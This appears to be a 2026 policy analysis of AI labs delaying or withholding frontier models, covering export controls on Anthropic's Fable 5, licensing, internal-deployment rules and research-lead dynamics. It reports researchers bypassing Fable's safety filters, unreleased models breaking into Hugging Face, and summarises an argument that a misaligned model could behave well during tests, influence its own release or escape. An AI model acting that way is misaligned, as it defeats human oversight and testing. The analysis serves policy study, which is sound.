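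The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and got it to identify software flaws. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers, who could get the same help from models that were still available.

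Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. DW reports that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

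### What rivals and customers did

*Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark when Anthropic withdrew it. OpenAI was about to launch a better model, GPT-5.6, which Altman said the company had planned to open to everyone on 26 June, five days before Fable returned. If the government had not intervened, OpenAI would have been selling its strongest model while Anthropic's was off the market.

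But the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at about 20 companies, each with government approval. Fable therefore came back at least a week before GPT-5.6 was generally available. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly in July, it pointed to benchmarks on which the strongest version, Sol, beat Fable (Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*). The two separate interventions worked a little like a common delay, though nobody seems to have designed them that way.

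Chinese developers faced no such delay. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the shutdown gave them an opening abroad and made people question whether they could rely on American AI.

There is little sign that Anthropic lost many customers for good. In August, Fable brought in only 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue from the businesses Ramp tracks, much less than the older Opus 4.8. But businesses mainly cited its price, according to *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* (Wright, 2026). They also disliked its data-retention rules, which let Anthropic study attempts to get around the filters.

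The interruption was also short, lasting 19 days. At the speed estimated for OpenRouter's customers, they would move less than a third of the way to their new long-run choices in that time, and Anthropic could still offer them Opus 4.8. A delay of several months imposed on one lab could hurt it far more.

### How voluntary the system is

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's withdrawal. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said it was acting at the government's request and didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". It had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve each customer.

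The executive order couldn't have created compulsory licensing on its own. Just Security points out that the administration would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress. Export law may pressure labs to comply with the voluntary system, because the department can use it against a lab that refuses a request.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues more fully that no single step amounts to a licence, but the action against Anthropic works as an implicit threat to every lab that later receives a request. The two cases support this reading. By Sacks' account, Anthropic refused a request and lost access to its own best products. OpenAI agreed to one and had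 clearance for a broad launch within two weeks.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. This secrecy makes the framework less effective at reducing release competition, because a lab can hold back without fear of falling behind only if it knows that its rivals face the same delay.

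### The weeks in which a model earns its money

Dean Ball made the commercial argument against delays in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that labs recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay is therefore "eating into the narrow window" in which a lab can make its money back. Ball had an interest in the matter, because Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that OpenAI had just made him its head of strategic futures.

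The OpenRouter data support the premise. The median frontier version there lost half its share of revenue in twelve weeks. Suppose a model's share keeps halving at that rate in a market of constant size. If rivals release on schedule, a delay of *t* weeks leaves the lab with this fraction of the model's lifetime revenue:

2^(−*t*/12)

A one-week delay costs about 6 percent of the revenue, a 30-day delay costs 22 percent, and the 90-day delay in the draft order would cost 52 percent.

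If every lab is 30 days late, however, the rival model that would have taken the customers away is late too. The earning period starts and ends a month later but is about as long as before. Waiting a month for its money costs the lab less than 1 percent of it at an interest rate of 10 percent a year, and the lab also loses some sales to open-weight models. Ball's argument is therefore fairly weak against a rule that binds every lab, though it is very strong against an order aimed at one.

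Ball also objects to limits on who may buy a model, even if every lab faces the same limits. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and Ball thinks nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved companies. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky similarly told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish", since investors may value labs less if the government can delay their best products (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

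### Developers outside the rule

A general rule in one country doesn't apply to developers elsewhere, and this matters more the longer the delay. The best open-weight models are about four and a half months behind the best publicly available models. A rule that delayed every closed lab's releases by 30 days would shrink that gap to three and a half months, and a 90-day delay would shrink it to about six weeks. With a five-month delay, the best model anyone could buy or download would probably be open-weight, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

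The lead might shrink more slowly than this, because some open-weight developers distil the closed labs' models and would also have to wait for their release. In hacking, though, the lead may already be gone. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones. If so, delaying only the American models would keep them from defenders while attackers could still use Chinese models with similar skills.

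Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though the American standards didn't exist yet. Enforcing shared standards would be difficult. Export controls on published weights can work only at particular chokepoints, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of court rulings has also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

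### Favouritism and self-interest

A rule also stops protecting labs from each other if officials apply it unevenly. Rozenshtein noted reports in June that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking skills. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly celebrated the export order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

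The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken the charge that the government was concerned only about Anthropic. OpenAI was still treated better, because it had to launch slowly while Anthropic had to withdraw a product customers were using. Cooperation before launch doesn't obviously explain the difference, since Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable's filters before release.

The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. Rivals would have a motive to encourage this. In the three-lab example, when the government delays one lab's model by three months, the other two labs each gain 4 percentage points of the market.

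Labs also have a commercial interest in general rules, because closed labs lose customers to open-weight models if a rule delays only them, while an equal delay for everyone leaves market shares unchanged. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Sacks and other critics say that acting on the closed labs' warnings about open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competitors.

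But the two companies want different rules. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. Axios reported that OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions.

### Which laws reach internal models

Most existing rules ask more of a lab that releases a model than of one that keeps it.

| Rule | Before release | Internal use |
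| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Public report on risks and testing | Confidential risk summary every quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Public report on risks and testing | Confidential risk summary every quarter; developers must register |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Evaluation and a detailed report on the model | General safety framework; reports of serious incidents |
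| US executive order | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No limit |

None of the first three laws sets a waiting period. A lab that had done its tests could publish the California report and release the model the same day. These laws may slow careless labs, but they do little to protect a careful lab from faster rivals.

California and New York both define deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company. But large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. A lab could use a withheld model for years while sending the state four summaries a year. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that regulators don't receive the test data behind these summaries and have no independent way to check them.

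The EU's position is less certain. The AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", which may include a lab's internal models. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but probably not a system that helps develop the lab's next commercial model. A lab must submit the detailed report only when it puts the model on the market. If the lab only uses the model internally, European regulators would mostly see its general safety framework, and would learn more if something went seriously wrong.

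The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the audits cover internal models, auditors could check what a lab says about them.

Rules on AI releases can easily miss models that labs withhold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced system without complying with its requirements, but it defines deployment as letting the system out of the developer's custody. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but officials would first need to know which developers to ask.

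### Delaying release without slowing development

If a rule delays every release by a month and nothing else changes, the gap between each lab's best internal model and its best public model grows by a month. If AI R&D automation doubles the pace of progress, that extra month equals two months of progress at today's speed.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mainly objects that a check at the point of release could come too late. Labs use models internally to help develop more capable successors. If a model has goals its developers didn't intend, it could give its successor similar goals. By the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be able to behave well during the tests, influence the decision about its own release, or escape. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for this objection, because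 the models that did it were unreleased.

One counterargument is that withholding a model keeps it from people who would use it to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The essay accepts that a delay probably reduces this danger in the short term, but argues that the benefit is less certain over one to five years because gradual releases help people prepare. It also argues that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but that blocking dangerous biology requests hinders defenders less than blocking dangerous hacking requests.

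The main counterargument in the essay is that a public model speeds up rivals' research. More dangerous systems then arrive sooner, and the leader's lead shrinks, which leaves it less time to spend on safety. The essay offers a guess that the benefits of release outweigh this harm and that filters could reduce it, but it estimates neither the benefits nor the harm.

A delay could also be a first step towards slower development. Officials who get used to testing models before release may later want to test them before internal use. According to the essay, this is possible, and people who support delays for this reason should say so.

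The objection is fairly weak for hacking, because a head start for defenders has a clear benefit and lasts only a few months. It is much stronger when the worry is that AI systems will get out of control. The tests under the June order measure hacking skill, so a model could pass them and still be unsafe to put in charge of AI research.

### Requiring labs to release or disclose

In a footnote, the essay suggests that a lab with a model that can do most or all of AI research should have to release it to the public before using it for its own research, the reverse of the usual order. The lab then couldn't gain a private research advantage by withholding the model. If the model were too dangerous to sell, the lab couldn't use it for research either, so withholding it would be much closer to pausing development.

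But the rule could backfire by giving labs a stronger motive to release than competition gives them today. A lab that had spent billions of dollars on a model would have to release it to get any research out of it. That added motive would have been dangerous in November 2026, when insiders were saying that OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models might be impossible to control. The rule would also be hard to enforce. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal models can move gradually from experiments to everyday work. Inspectors may therefore be unable to identify a clear first day of use.

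A milder rule would require disclosure. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report how their internal models compare with their public ones, what work the internal models do, how long they run without human direction, and roughly how many employees can use them. Labs would publish test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see the sensitive details. Anthropic has already done some of this. It published test results for Mythos Preview while withholding the model, and reported that the model had made its staff about four times as productive on average.

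Disclosure might make competition worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a lab reveals it has moved a lot of computing power to internal use, its rivals may feel they have to speed up their own internal research. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms suggests the opposite, because each firm finds it easier to go slowly if it would soon learn that the other had sped up. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the labs are doing when the reports begin. Labs would be reassured if the reports showed everyone going slowly, but more inclined to race if the reports showed a race already under way. A regulator could avoid encouraging a race by keeping the reports confidential, but then labs that were holding back would have no way of knowing whether their rivals were too.

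## How large a lead lets a lab ignore its rivals

A lab that is far enough ahead can withhold its best model without its rivals' agreement or a government rule. The size of the lead it needs depends on whether that lead has to keep customers, last longer than the lab's money, or put the lab's research beyond its rivals' reach.

### Three tests of a lead

To keep its customers, the lab needs a public model that beats the best model any rival has, including models the rival hasn't released. This is the case when

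lead > internal–public gap

If a lab has a 10-month lead and sells a model four months behind its own best, it can leave that model on sale unchanged for about six months, even if a rival releases its best model.

To survive on its savings, the lab needs

cash / monthly shortfall > months of withholding

A lab can hold back its best model without having a lead, as Google did with LaMDA. A hypothetical lab with $60 billion in cash could last 10 to 18 months, depending on how many sales it lost. A lead helps because customers leave more slowly.

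To stay out of reach, the lab has to improve at least as fast as its fastest rival. If the rival is faster, it catches up after

lead / (rival's speed − lab's speed)

months. A rival that works 1.25 times as fast as the lab needs 24 months to close a six-month lead. A lab could pass this test and still lose most of its customers, if it let its public model get too old while its research pulled ahead.

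### Leads between public models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that the top spot has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. A lab could have led for longer than its individual models did by replacing its own top model with a better one.

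A lead can disappear within weeks, as Anthropic's did in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By Epoch AI's estimate, frontier scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. By 26 November, the two companies' best models were tied at 174, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

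OpenAI must already have had something close to GPT-6.2 Astra when Fable 5.2 came out, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's best internal model was shorter than its four-month public lead.

Other tests put the labs in a slightly different order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but finds it weak at software engineering. Its predecessor had the same weakness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Programmers bring in the most revenue, so a lab with a large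 lead in mathematics might still be unable to ignore a rival whose model writes better code.

Closed labs have a longer lead over open-weight developers. Epoch AI puts the average at four months in 2026, or eight ECI points. That pace is faster than 15 points a year, and at that pace Fable's five points would equal only two and a half months. For hacking skills, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lead at six to seven months, although two security evaluations in June had found Chinese models level with American ones.

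No lab clearly passes the customer test on these figures. Nardo guesses that labs sell models three to six months behind their best, and public leads over the nearest closed rival have mostly been shorter than that.

### What public scores hide

The lead that matters is between internal models, and outsiders can't measure it. It equals

public lead + lab's internal–public gap − rival's internal–public gap

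If two labs sell equally good models, but one is hiding six months of progress and the other is hiding three, the first has a three-month lead that no public index would show. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* likewise warns that closed labs holding back stronger models have a larger lead over open-weight developers than it can measure.

Even the public scores are imprecise. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A lab deciding whether it can ignore a rival would be relying on rough estimates of how capable the rival's public models are and guesses about its unreleased ones.

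### How quickly leads shrink

Zhang and colleagues measured what happens after a release improves a developer's position. From March 2024 to October 2026, they compared the best public model from each of 22 developers with the average for the five leading developers. In 47 cases, a developer's own release improved its position by at least 0.15 standard deviations. The table converts the average lead into months, using the frontier's pace of 1.03 standard deviations a year.

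| Time since the release | Lead, in standard deviations | Lead, in months of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same month | 0.51 | 5.9 |
| Six months | 0.33 | 3.8 |
| Twelve months | 0.20 | 2.3 |

The fitted rate of decline is 0.74 log points a year, which halves a lead in about 11 months. But the 90 percent interval runs from 0.17 to 1.42, so the halving time could be anywhere from six months to four years. Counting only jumps of at least 0.25 standard deviations gives an interval that includes zero decline.

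These leads are measured against an average, so the nearest rival may have been much closer. Developers also maintained them by releasing newer models, so if a lab stopped releasing, its public lead would shrink much faster. Its internal lead might last longer, because rivals couldn't buy or distil the models behind it.

### When a lead grows instead

A lab's lead can grow if its best model speeds up its research more than rivals' models speed up theirs. Suppose a lab is three months ahead and makes progress 1.5 times as fast as its rival. It gains half a month every month, so after a year it is 3 + 12 × (1.5 − 1) = 9 months ahead, measured in months of progress at the rival's speed.

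Now suppose the lab releases the model, and the rival uses it to work 1.3 times as fast as before. After 12 months, the lab is only 3 + 12 × (1.5 − 1.3) = 5.4 months ahead. At its new speed, the rival could reach the point the lab has reached in a little over four months. If the lab had withheld the model, that would have taken the rival nine months at its old speed.

But withholding costs the lab sales, and sales pay for computers.

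| What the lab does | Lab's speed | Rival's speed | Lead after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds, with no loss of research funds | 1.5 | 1 | 9 months |
| Releases | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.4 months |
| Withholds, and lost sales slow its research | 1.2 | 1 | 5.4 months |

If the lost revenue slows the lab from 1.5 to 1.2, it ends the year with the same lead it would have had if it had released the model, but with less money. The 1.3 may also be too high at first, because a rival only three months behind has an internal model nearly as good as the one it would rent.

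The example keeps both speeds constant. If the lab's speed advantage grew in proportion to its lead, the three-month lead would grow to about 22 months after a year (3 × e²). If internal leads instead shrank at the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate for public ones, it would fall to 1.4 months. So a small lead could grow very large or disappear, depending on whether better AI speeds up a lab's research enough to outweigh everything that helps rivals catch up.

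### Measured speedups at Anthropic

The best evidence on research speed comes from METR, an outside evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's central estimate of recent progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

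The estimate varies with the method. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the tests also have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

The acceleration is less clear from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at those models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

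The AI Futures Project drew a much bigger conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a gain roughly equal to 80 percent of METR's 90 percent increase. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Unless labs deliberately slow down, the forecasters now all expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

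None of this measures Anthropic's lead. A speedup of 1.7 compares Anthropic with its own past, and OpenAI uses AI for research too. If OpenAI's speedup is 1.5, Anthropic's lead grows each month by only 0.2 months of progress at the old pace, or 2.4 months a year. If OpenAI's speedup is also 1.7, the lead stays the same, but OpenAI could make that much progress in less time than before.

Today's leads of a few months are too short to let a lab ignore its rivals, but faster research could make them long enough. If a lab had a model that made its research five times faster, and its rival needed three more months to build a similar one, the lab would add 3 × (5 − 1) = 12 months of ordinary progress to its lead in that time.

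### What helps rivals catch up

Adding AI researchers speeds up progress less than their numbers would suggest, because they have limited computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour a lab would need to double its overall rate of progress. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so the algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of improvement in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, and the lab needs four to nine times as much labour.

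Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speedup from internal models at around twelve. Under the same square-root rule, a lab would need the equivalent of forty times its human labour to double its pace on algorithms again without adding computers.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a lab producing many times as much code hasn't sped up its research by nearly as much. An engineer who spends half the week coding can at most double their output if AI makes the coding instant and nothing else changes. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions.

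Diminishing returns help the follower more than the leader, because the leader has to find the next idea while the follower can still use the last one. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating over the next year, and Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within that time. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

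Computing power protects the two leading American labs better against Chinese rivals than against each other. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China only about 10 percent. The gap between the two labs is much smaller. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

A lab that withholds its model so that rivals can't distill it can still lose its lead to a spy, a hacker or an engineer who changes jobs. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces researchers, and maybe its weights. A thief with only the recipe would still have to train the model, but one with the weights could start using it almost at once, erasing a nine-month lead. Anthropic evidently takes the risk of losing a recipe seriously, since it told METR that its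 redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

Rivals don't need a leak if they find the same ideas themselves. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models in late 2024, other labs soon built their own, and o1's lead on the ECI lasted little more than three months. This is the strongest historical reason to doubt a runaway lead. November's tie is a more recent reason. Anthropic had been speeding up for a year, but its public models and OpenAI's were still level.

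*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) adds some evidence about how far public models are from replacing researchers. None of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, including these two, met the organisation's standard for an employee. The unreleased models may be better, but a lab whose AI still needs a lot of human help is unlikely to leave a well-funded rival far behind.

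### The price of a long lead

A long lead also makes selling more attractive because, as Kantrowitz argued, the leader can charge a high markup. The demand model Zhang and colleagues use gives an idea of how much a lead is worth. In it, the most profitable margin, as a fraction of the price, is

1 / (λ(1 − *S*) + ε)

where *S* is the lab's market share, λ is how readily buyers switch over price and ε is how much they cut their usage when the price rises. A bigger share means a bigger margin.

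The table starts with three equal labs and assumes that rivals keep their prices fixed. It sets λ to 2, near the top of the estimated range, and ε to 0.5, an invented value.

| Lead of the model on sale | Market share | Price, as a multiple of cost | Profit from sales (no lead = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 2.0 | 100 |
| 3.5 months | 38% | 2.4 | 170 |
| 12 months | 59% | 4.2 | 470 |

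A lab that is a year ahead can sell a model only 3.5 months ahead of its rivals', hold back its better ones and still earn 70 percent more than it would with no lead, so it doesn't have to release anything better. But it could earn almost three times as much again by selling its best model, so it gives up far more money by withholding that model than a lab in a close race does.

I expect many companies to release their best model for the revenue, but the choice depends on how much they value their research lead. In the earlier example, a release shortened the lab's lead by 3.6 months over a year. A lab that expects AI to replace its researchers soon might decide that no price customers would pay could make up for that loss.

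No lab seems to have this kind of pricing power now. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra, and businesses had already complained about what Anthropic charged for Fable 5. Kan and colleagues think Fable 5.2 is too expensive for many tasks.

### An unreleased model as a threat

A withheld model might help a lab keep its lead by discouraging competitors from spending what it takes to challenge it. Suppose an entrant needs $10 billion to build a frontier model. It expects to earn $15 billion if the leading lab does nothing, but only $4 billion if the lab responds by releasing something better. If the entrant puts the probability of that release at *q*, it expects to earn $(15 − 11*q*) billion, so it should stay out if *q* is above about 45 percent.

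Economists have made this argument about factories. Michael Spence suggested in 1977 that a company could keep spare capacity to deter entrants, and Avinash Dixit pointed out in 1980 that the threat works only if the company would still want to use the capacity after a rival entered. A finished model fits that condition well, because the lab has already paid for the training and would win back customers by releasing the model.

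Zhang and colleagues' calculations give the idea some support. In one version of their investment game, a lab 0.3 standard deviations behind its rivals, or about three and a half months, invests almost nothing because catching up a little would gain it too few customers. But that result is about models on sale. A withheld model takes no customers until the lab releases it, so it can deter competitors only if they know about it and believe the lab would release it. Anthropic gave competitors a good deal of information about Mythos Preview when it published the test results in April.

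The lead doesn't appear to have deterred any rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks later, and by October Google's Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. The hardest developers to deter this way are those with government backing and companies like Google, which can pay for AI out of other profits.

The threat is even less believable if the lab is withholding its model because the model is dangerous. The lab could make the threat believable again by finishing the safeguards, but it would then lose its main reason for withholding the model.
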